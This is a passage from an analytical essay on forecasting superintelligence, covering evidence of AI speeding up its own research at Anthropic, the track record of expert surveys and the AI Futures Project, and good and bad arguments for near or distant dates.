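METR's main estimate compares the average pace in two periods, so it can't by itself show whether the pace is still rising. In the earlier example, an index that used to gain 15 points a year gained 28.5 in the last year. It could have gained them at a steady pace, or its pace could have climbed evenly over the year from 15 points a year to 42. The speed-up is 1.9 times in both cases, but if the trend continued, the index would gain another 28.5 points next year in the first case and 55.5 in the second.

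Cotra writes in the subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's pace shows how an extrapolation could be that short. The company took two years, up to October 2025, to make a certain amount of progress, and then one year to make the same amount again. If the time keeps halving, the next equal step takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so all the remaining steps together take one more year.

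If software becomes three times as efficient each year at the old pace, in line with the estimate by Genewein and colleagues, it becomes nine times as efficient in two years. For each ninefold gain to take half as long as the last, $r$ would have to be about 1.3 if $b$ is 1. But in the example with growing computing power, AI also doubled the pace of progress, and there $r$ was only 0.5. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore consistent with both strong feedback and feedback much too weak to sustain itself. It fits the weak case somewhat less well, because AI produces the full doubling in that example only after it has taken over the research, whereas people still do much of the research at Anthropic.

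The history of Anthropic's models doesn't settle whether AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz says the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's own scores for Claude Opus 4.7, which followed it, put that model back on the trend from before Mythos. One unusually large or successful model could produce such a jump without AI speeding up its own development. The unreleased models from the second half of 2026 make that explanation much less likely, as Mowshowitz argues, because they continue the faster trend. They are evidence that the faster pace has lasted for several months, and weaker evidence that it is still increasing.

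METR believes that AI's share of the acceleration has grown since late 2025. If so, better models have probably been making research faster, which would suggest some feedback. But Anthropic could also have made a large one-time gain by learning to use models that were already good enough. A laboratory can move from asking a chatbot for advice to running hundreds of agents only once, although it can keep replacing the agents with better ones.

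The two readings lead to different predictions for 2027, provided that Anthropic doesn't deliberately slow down. The company will repeat the past year's progress by about October if the pace stays at twice the old one, or by about April if the time keeps halving. Six months of scores would be a noisy test, since METR's interval from a whole year of scores was 1.5 to 2.8. The scores would also have to include unreleased models, and Anthropic decides whether anyone outside the company sees those.

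## What forecasters have predicted and how they fared

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Enough of those dates have passed to give some idea of how far to trust newer forecasts, including those for 2027, which nobody can check yet.

### Old promises and old denials

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. In the late 1950s Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty years for one to beat the champion.

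Confident people have also erred by expecting too little. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team had a reactor running in Chicago. Rutherford knew the subject better than almost anyone alive. He was right that firing particles at atoms uses far more energy than it releases, because so few of the particles hit a nucleus, but he didn't foresee that one splitting nucleus could set off the next.

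A milder example from AI is the astrophysicist Piet Hut's 1997 remark to the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016.

People retell these stories because the errors were so large. Nobody collects the cases in which a physicist called some scheme hopeless and was right. So the stories show that experts can be badly wrong in both directions, but not which error is more common.

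In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after making their prediction, and the predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern as those whose dates lay ahead. A distance of about twenty years is suspiciously convenient, because it is near enough to interest people and far enough away that the forecaster won't soon look foolish.

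Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like everybody else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Their finding that predictions cluster at 15 to 25 years is therefore better supported.

A collection like this also has an unavoidable bias. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012 on any definition then in use, so every forecast of an earlier date had failed. No one can show that a forecast of 2150 is too late until human-level AI arrives, so we would see a long list of failed early forecasts whether it was ten years away or two hundred. To find out whether forecasters also guess too late, we have to look at smaller milestones along the way.

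### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys of published AI researchers since 2016. The main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people in autumn 2023. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the results of the fourth.

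| When researchers answered | Even odds that machines can do every task | Years away | Even odds that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | More than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before most of the progress in AI agents. About 10% of the people invited replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed those from people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found the names of people to invite. The 2042 date reflects what respondents thought in December 2024, and we can only guess that they would give an earlier one in late 2026.

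The predicted dates have only moved earlier. If researchers could see that coming, they should have made a larger change straight away, since a date you expect to move earlier is already too late. Still, the dates moved by a total of one year over six of the eight years, and nearly all the movement followed the release of ChatGPT. This record is too short to prove that researchers habitually react too slowly.

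### One event with two dates

The last two columns of dates in the table describe nearly the same event. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later in 2023 and still 56 years later in the fourth round.

Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations, so few individuals can have contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool. The group asked about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the group asked about occupations gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

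Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differed, though they offer several possibilities. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may not have thought of physical work until they read "occupation". Others may have estimated when employers *would* automate every job, despite an instruction to consider only whether it was feasible.

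The order of the questions could also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Anybody who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date. One might think that this makes the later date the more careful one. However, the largest group of answers about the last jobs to go, 91 of them, named computing and mathematical work, where AI has since advanced fastest. (Some may have meant that AI research itself would go last because everything else would follow from it, which is more defensible.)

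A second difference in wording had a smaller but still large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, to 2040, and the second group's a wait of 34 years, to 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two.

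The wording moved the answer by 17 years, more than the 13-year drop in the headline date between 2022 and 2023. The drop is still more informative than the date itself, because AI Impacts used almost the same wording each time. If a question makes people answer 20 years too late in both surveys, the error cancels when we subtract one date from the other.

### Milestones that came early

The 2023 survey also included 39 narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be tested. Researchers gave even odds that AI could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal within 22 years, and that it could solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, by around 2050. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. If the proof by Claude and Levent Alpöge holds up, as Mowshowitz assumes, AI solved it about 24 years earlier than forecast, though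 with a human partner.

A forecast of even odds within 27 years leaves some chance of arrival in the first three, so an early arrival doesn't by itself refute it. The forecast was still a bad miss on one of the hardest items on the list. Researchers had also expected AI to be able to wire a new house (17 years) before it could do either kind of mathematics, so they were partly wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. A group that gets the order wrong could predict too late a date for mathematics and too early a date for electricians' work, and the date for "every task" depends on whichever ability comes last.

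The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's spring 2026 results. The figure people quote is a median of 2050 for AGI, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel was predicting the year in which most of its own members would agree that such a system existed, which could be later than the year it appeared.

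The 2050 date is also conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. If it does, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. On the same condition, superforecasters gave 2047 instead of 2050.

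AI Impacts' respondents, surveyed more than a year before the panel, gave an earlier date, 2042, for a harder milestone. Their milestone requires a machine to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than a person. If people were working carefully from the definitions, the harder milestone would have the later date.

The panel also predicted test results, which are easier to check. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that any measured model could complete with 80% success was 1.5 hours on METR's scale. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces a METR chart that shows the same model at about four hours, above both forecasts.

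Experts also forecast slower progress than the trend implied. They gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings, and at one doubling every four months, that would take less than ten months, until early 2027. Someone who expected a plateau could reasonably say 2030, but progress in the following three weeks gave no reason to expect one.

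### Forecasts for a single year

People's accuracy on short-range forecasts might help show whose long-range dates to trust. Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
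| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts of test scores were respectable, especially the one for FrontierMath. The revenue forecast missed by much more, partly because the survey's starting figure was months out of date. The true figure was about $6.4 billion, but tripling even that gives only $19.2 billion. The same enthusiasts who underestimated revenue expected the public to become far more worried than it did.

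Half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later, whose slight lead could easily be luck. This makes sense because people with late dates often expect scores to rise just as fast as everyone else does, but doubt that high scores bring AI close to doing whole jobs. A year of test results can't show which group is right about timing, and a good record at predicting benchmarks is only modest evidence that a forecaster's date for superintelligence is right.

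It is modest evidence even about next year's benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421 forecasters, made new predictions on 14 January 2026. Within about two months, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that those about software "already feel much too conservative".

### The moving dates of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of superintelligence have drawn wide attention and have moved both earlier and later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

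The difference between the most likely year and the median year is easy to miss. Suppose you give superintelligence a 3% chance of arriving before 2027, then 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2031. You could reasonably set a scenario in 2027 while thinking there was an 85% chance that superintelligence would arrive in a different year.

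At the end of December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates. Its representative values were May 2031 for an AI that fully automates coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Japanese commentator 一色 (2026), who stresses that these aren't fixed dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Kokotajlo said things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and gave his own date as around 2030. According to the software company Apolo's blog, his median for superintelligence in January was 2031 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the mid-2030s. So 2034 wasn't the whole group's date, and the seven-year delay reported in headlines came from comparing a most likely year with something closer to a median.

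Then the dates came forward again.

| Forecast made in | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Dates became slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's revised task set and results from newly tested models among the reasons for the April change. In August, the AI Futures Project (2026) wrote that its forecasters felt somewhat more confident because they thought both their model and their evidence had improved. The largest change in the forecasts came three months later. By then, Kokotajlo had given an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland and colleagues now all thought it likely in 2027.

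The forecasters' dates swung so far partly because they depended on a poorly measured quantity, how much AI will speed up research before coding is automated. 一色 attributes the December delay to physical limits on power, data centres and chips, but the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that the date for automated coding moved three to five years later in large part because the forecasters now expected less of this speedup. METR's November report estimated a speedup far above what they had assumed, which led them to move the date earlier again.

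The number surprised others too. In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Test scores rising twice as fast at one company is a large step in that direction with three years to go, but it doesn't settle the forecast, because the pace of test scores is a different quantity and hasn't tripled.

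In early 2026 the AI Futures Project also graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The biggest problem was the estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. Replying to readers' comments, the project explained that the scenario had started from too high a figure because it came out before a METR study that found AI was slowing programmers down. By late 2025 the speed-up was about what the forecasters had thought it was at the beginning of the year. They suggested that this "arguably" made the grade too harsh, since the speed-up had grown a good deal from its lower starting point.

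How accurate the same scenario looks now depends on which of its predictions one checks. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI is already speeding up research as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. Naam, however, argues that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that agents can handle. If the scenario underestimated the research speedup and overestimated agents' performance on real tasks, someone could call it vindicated or refuted by citing only one of these results.

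Lifland's median moved by about three years, mostly because of a single report, and the new date is at most about a year away. Another report could move it as far again, so anyone planning around this group's current date should allow for an error of several years, however good the modelling is. Large revisions aren't a fault in themselves, because forecasters should change their estimates when they learn something new.

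### Pinker's predictions

Sceptics have made predictions too, although they seldom give dates that can be checked. In an open letter, Alexander reviews Steven Pinker's statements about language models from 2019 to 2023. He says that Pinker began to doubt in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 they argued over models that couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to answer correctly and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 was able to.

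In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models at the time couldn't infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

Alexander chose these statements while arguing against Pinker, so they may not be a fair sample. The last is weaker than a prediction that progress would stop, because AI could improve steadily without improving exponentially. But at least one measure, METR's 50% time horizon, did grow exponentially, rising more than 250-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

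Like Rutherford, Pinker described a real limitation of existing systems and wrongly expected it to last, as he has since admitted. This error counts against predicting what the next models won't be able to do from the mistakes current models make. It has less bearing on his argument that intelligence is many abilities instead of one, because someone could accept that and still expect all of them to improve.

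### How wide a forecast should be

Given this record, an honest forecast has to cover a wide range of dates, and some of the people best known for early dates do give wide ranges. Alexander, who helped write the 2027 scenario, defines AGI in *My AI Opinions* as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so the middle half of his forecast spans eighteen years. He leaves room for very late dates partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

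Researchers now disagree about whether AGI, or even superintelligence, already exists. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), in October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. About 22% thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought nobody could build it. Cybernews also asked about superintelligence, which most surveys leave out. About 6% thought it already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it could take more than 25. The sample was small and recruited online, so the results can't be generalized to the whole field, but they make it hard to claim that experts agree on either a near or a distant date.

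Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions, but averaging them doesn't give a reliable date. Simon's error is a reason to keep some probability on the second half of the century even when progress looks fast, and the mathematics forecasts are a reason to keep a good deal on the next few years, even for someone whose median is 2050. A person who is 95% sure that superintelligence will arrive before 2030, or 95% sure that it won't arrive before 2050, would need much better evidence than a date from any of these surveys or models.

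## Good and bad reasons for thinking it far off

Many people think superintelligence is far off without having consulted a survey or a forecasting model. They point out that it hasn't happened yet, it sounds like science fiction, they can't see how anyone would build it, or progress looks slow. Each observation supports a late date only if we would be more likely to make it if superintelligence were far off than if it were near. The same test applies to reasons for expecting it soon.

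### "It hasn't happened yet"

Bayes' rule puts the test into numbers. It gives the odds between two hypotheses, $A$ and $B$, after an observation $E$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the observation is under each hypothesis. Let $A$ be arrival in 2070, $B$ arrival in 2028, and $E$ the absence of superintelligence in 2026. Both hypotheses imply $E$, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

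What the absence does rule out is dates that have already passed. Suppose somebody held the beliefs in the middle column ten years ago.

| Arrival | Belief in 2016 | Belief after ten years without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2026 | 10% | 0% |
| 2027 to 2036 | 20% | 22% |
| 2037 to 2076 | 40% | 44% |
| Later, or never | 30% | 33% |

The lost 10% goes to the other rows in proportion, so the coming decade looks slightly more likely than it did in 2016. A long run of failures can also be evidence that the problem is harder than people thought, which lowers the chance of success in every future year. That effect is small unless people first expected quick success.

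The argument is much better if the thing that hasn't happened is an early sign of superintelligence. If superintelligence were due in 2028, we would expect AI to be doing a good deal of research work by now. If no AI had been able to write a working program in 2026, that would be strong evidence against that date. But OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks, so anyone who argues this way has to name signs that are still missing, such as learning on the job.

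A related complaint is that human-level AI has always been twenty years away. A comment on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses a 20-sided die to show that such forecasts needn't be mistaken. If you roll until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 more rolls at every point, including just before the last one. The same goes for a technology with a constant one-in-twenty chance of arriving each year. A forecast date that keeps receding is therefore consistent with the technology arriving next year, but is no reason to expect that.

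### "It sounds like science fiction"

In September 2026 the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx wrote in Zeteo that a superintelligence turning on its creators sounds like the plot of a blockbuster film. People often judge how likely something is by how strange it sounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls this the absurdity heuristic. It is usually a good rule, because it lets you dismiss claims such as a stranger's offer to turn your $1,000 into a million by Friday without studying the plan.

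The same rule has led people to reject evolution because it seemed absurd that monkeys could turn into humans. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander asks how to avoid this kind of mistake and quotes Yudkowsky's answer, which is to learn where the rule fails. It fails when we understand the mechanism well enough to calculate the result. Most objects fall, but anyone who has compared the weight of a helium balloon with the weight of the air it displaces should expect it to rise. The rule also fails when good general evidence contradicts a first impression, and when the subject changes too fast for past experience to be a guide. Yudkowsky's main example of the last case is technology over fifty years. Engineers first sent the human voice across the Atlantic in 1915, two years after prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for telling investors that this would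 soon happen.

We remember de Forest's prediction because it came true, and most predictions that sound absurd probably don't. But even if nine in ten fail, that can't justify treating one as practically impossible. Suppose you bet $99 against $1 that each of ten such predictions will fail. If nine fail and one comes true, you win $9 and lose $99.

Superintelligence's resemblance to films is even weaker evidence that it is far off. Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) would have had a murderous computer whether superintelligence was sixty years away or six hundred. Strangeness is a fair reason to start with a low probability when we know nothing else, but it should count for little once we have measurements of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

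### "I can't see how to do it"

Experts often think superintelligence is far off because they can't see how to build it, and Yudkowsky's essay is the best-known reply. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky's point is that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether it is a few years away or decades away. He doesn't infer that something is about to happen whenever an expert says "fifty years", since people also said that flight was decades away when it really was.

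Suppose a typical researcher would say "I can't see how" 99% of the time if the breakthrough were forty years away, and 80% of the time if it were two years away. If we started with even odds, hearing this would raise the chance of a forty-year wait to only 55%. A member of the leading project might say it only 30% of the time two years beforehand, so hearing it from them would raise the chance to 77%.

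The difference matters because, as Yudkowsky stresses, the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts have only average knowledge of the field. One sceptic replied under the essay that a laboratory could be hiding a strong AI, but that seeing no sign of one is still weak evidence that none exists. Both points seem right, and they mean that outsiders should pay attention to people in the leading laboratories, even though those people may profit from what they say.

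Researchers may also judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back you would have to go for one graduate student today to be able to do, in a week, anything the whole field could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years. Companies pay their best researchers to work on whatever is still difficult, so the work will feel difficult to them however close they are to superintelligence.

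At a conference where famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. Programs were getting 50–60% right, and the researcher was confident they wouldn't reach 80–90% in two years. Within months, a paper reported up to 70%. This didn't refute the prediction, and language models didn't pass 90% until 2019. But anyone who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to rule out something much smaller for two years, and most of the panel gave no example.

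The title of Yudkowsky's essay comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and that AGI will have no such alarm because every sign of it will be open to dispute. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* supports him by listing feats that people once proposed as signs, including playing chess and Go and creating art. AI achieved them without any general agreement that AGI was close.

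The people who stayed calm sometimes had good reason. Yudkowsky himself points out that the first impressive feats tend to be ones whose difficulty people had overestimated. IBM's Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 showed mainly that a computer could play chess well without anything like general intelligence. The same caution applies to the mathematical results of 2026, which may partly show that mathematics suits machines unusually well.

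Grace (2021) disagrees about how people come to take a danger seriously. She describes a rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm added, in which the people surrounded by actors still stayed put. She thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence accumulates, they discuss it, and a few individuals risk looking foolish early. She accepts that embarrassment slows this response, but doesn't think it prevents it.

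Events in November 2026 partly support each of them. METR's report on Anthropic changed some forecasts by years, which fits Grace's account of gradual persuasion. But it didn't produce agreement, since Tadepalli endorsed most of the report and still doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027.

"I can't see how" is a good argument for a distant date when somebody knows what is missing and how long it will take to supply. When NASA launched the New Horizons probe towards Pluto in 2006, anyone who knew its speed could predict that close-up pictures were about nine years away. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the steps to superintelligence. But that ignorance doesn't make an early date likely. Yudkowsky thinks people can rarely predict such breakthroughs confidently more than a year or two ahead, which counts against a confident forecast of 2031 as much as one of 2070.

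### "Progress looks slow"

People tend to extend growth in a straight line even when it is exponential, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially, and most of the answers were far too low. In 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that many Americans thought coronavirus cases were growing by a steady amount, when each increase was larger than the last.

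The bias could make a forecast much too long. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person five minutes, and this length doubles every six months. It will reach 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work, after 11 doublings, or five and a half years. Halfway through that period, the system can do tasks that take a person a little under four hours, which is only 2% of the way to the goal. Someone who extended that progress in a straight line would expect to wait about another 120 years, when the real wait is less than three.

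The example depends on the doublings continuing. Real growth eventually levels off, so anyone who extends every curve exponentially will sometimes be too early by just as much. Alexander's point that nobody knows where AI progress will level off is a good reply to someone who assumes it will stop just below the human level, but it also allows for an early plateau.

Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale, since the same progress can be a straight line on Epoch's capability index and a steepening curve in METR's time horizons. Neither scale measures the distance to superintelligence, so "progress looks slow" is a good argument only if it refers to a particular quantity with a known target. The 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks is a fair example. By a rough calculation, it hardly changed between March and October 2026, and an AI that replaces researchers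 would probably need a much longer one.

### Starting from other technologies

A better argument for scepticism is that ambitious technologies usually take a long time, so without special knowledge we should expect the same of AI. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, which means starting from how similar projects turned out before considering the details of this one.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) turned the idea into a calculation about AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He treated each year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, as an attempt that could have succeeded. The simplest rule for such problems, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year. Applied in 1956,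 it gives a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, which is absurdly high.

Davidson chose a lower starting figure by looking at four kinds of case.

| Comparison | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | About 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic reading |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
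| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

He considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on roughly 1 in 300. In his model this implies a 25% chance of success within a century.

Every failure should then lower the estimate a little. If the first-year chance is $1/N$, then after $n$ failed years the chance for the next year is $1/(N+n)$, in the version of the rule that Davidson prefers. With $N = 300$ and 70 failures, it has fallen from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. The chance of ten more failures in a row is

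$$\frac{369}{370} \times \frac{370}{371} \times \dots \times \frac{378}{379} = \frac{369}{379}$$

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%. Seventy years of failure have reduced the yearly chance by only about a fifth. Anyone who began by expecting a wait of centuries should hardly be surprised by seven decades without success.

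But calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total AI research as an attempt. He set the chance per attempt so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. He estimated that AI research had grown by about 11% a year, which gives it roughly 2.5 times as many attempts a year. The past 70 years then count as about 174 ordinary years, and the next ten as about 25. The same formula gives 25/498, or 5%. This method increases both past failures and future attempts, but the added future attempts have more effect because the starting figure of 300 stays the same.

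He made a similar calculation using each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run. To compare the two, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. He estimated that total AI research had doubled about once in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. These are his 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

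| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimate based on compute is higher partly because he gave half the weight to a recent start date, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. He combined the methods, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and at 20% by 2100.

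Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that the result depends very heavily on the first-year chance. A commenter on its LessWrong copy calls the method "useless", arguing that there was no clear first attempt at AGI and no sensible probability to give it. Davidson replies to this sort of objection that the attempts needn't be real. They are a way to produce a spread of dates, and one can argue directly about whether a 25% chance in the first century of research was reasonable. That seems easier to discuss than the odds in 1957.

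A more serious limitation is that the model, by design, leaves out how good AI is. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its short-range forecasts too high, because AI was plainly far from AGI. By 2026 the omission may make them too low. We can add the missing evidence by applying Bayes' rule to the 5% from the research count, which is odds of 1 to 19. If AI's achievements since 2021 are ten times as likely in a world that gets AGI within ten years as in one that doesn't, the odds become 10 to 19, or 34%. If they are only three times as likely, the probability is 14%.

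Those factors are guesses, but the same calculation shows that a very low forecast requires an extremely low starting estimate. Somebody who accepts the factor of ten and still gives AGI only a 1% chance in the next decade must have started from about 0.1%. In calendar years, that means a first-year chance of roughly 1 in 10,000, with even odds only after about ten thousand years of research. It would be more reasonable to dispute the factor of ten. The outside view therefore gives good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in the next few years, and somewhat more reason to doubt that superintelligence will, but it doesn't justify ruling either out.

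### Bad reasons for thinking it near

Detailed scenarios can make an early date seem more likely than it is. In the 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason. But an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason, because the second includes the first.

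If a month-by-month scenario such as "AI 2027" makes fifteen claims, each with an 85% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all fifteen are true is about 9%. Yudkowsky calls such details burdensome, and admits that one of his own stories about AGI is implausibly specific. But the chance of superintelligence by the scenario's date could be higher than 9%, since it could also arrive in ways the scenario doesn't describe. The same arithmetic applies to a story in which progress stalls in 2029 and a new method succeeds in 2055.

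Agreement among people who study the subject can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 people think about superintelligence and 100 of them conclude that it is near. Forty of those 100 go to work on AI risk, along with nine of the other 900. A survey of the field would find that 82% expect superintelligence soon, compared with 10% of everyone who considered the question. The 40 may still be right, and may have joined because they looked harder at the evidence, but the 82% doesn't show either. Critics of AI are a selected group too, since people seldom build a career on a position they don't believe in.

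Even people who reach their views honestly may all rely on one source. If five people each have independent evidence that doubles the odds of an early date, their combined evidence multiplies the odds by 32, but if their evidence all comes from the same METR report, the odds only double.

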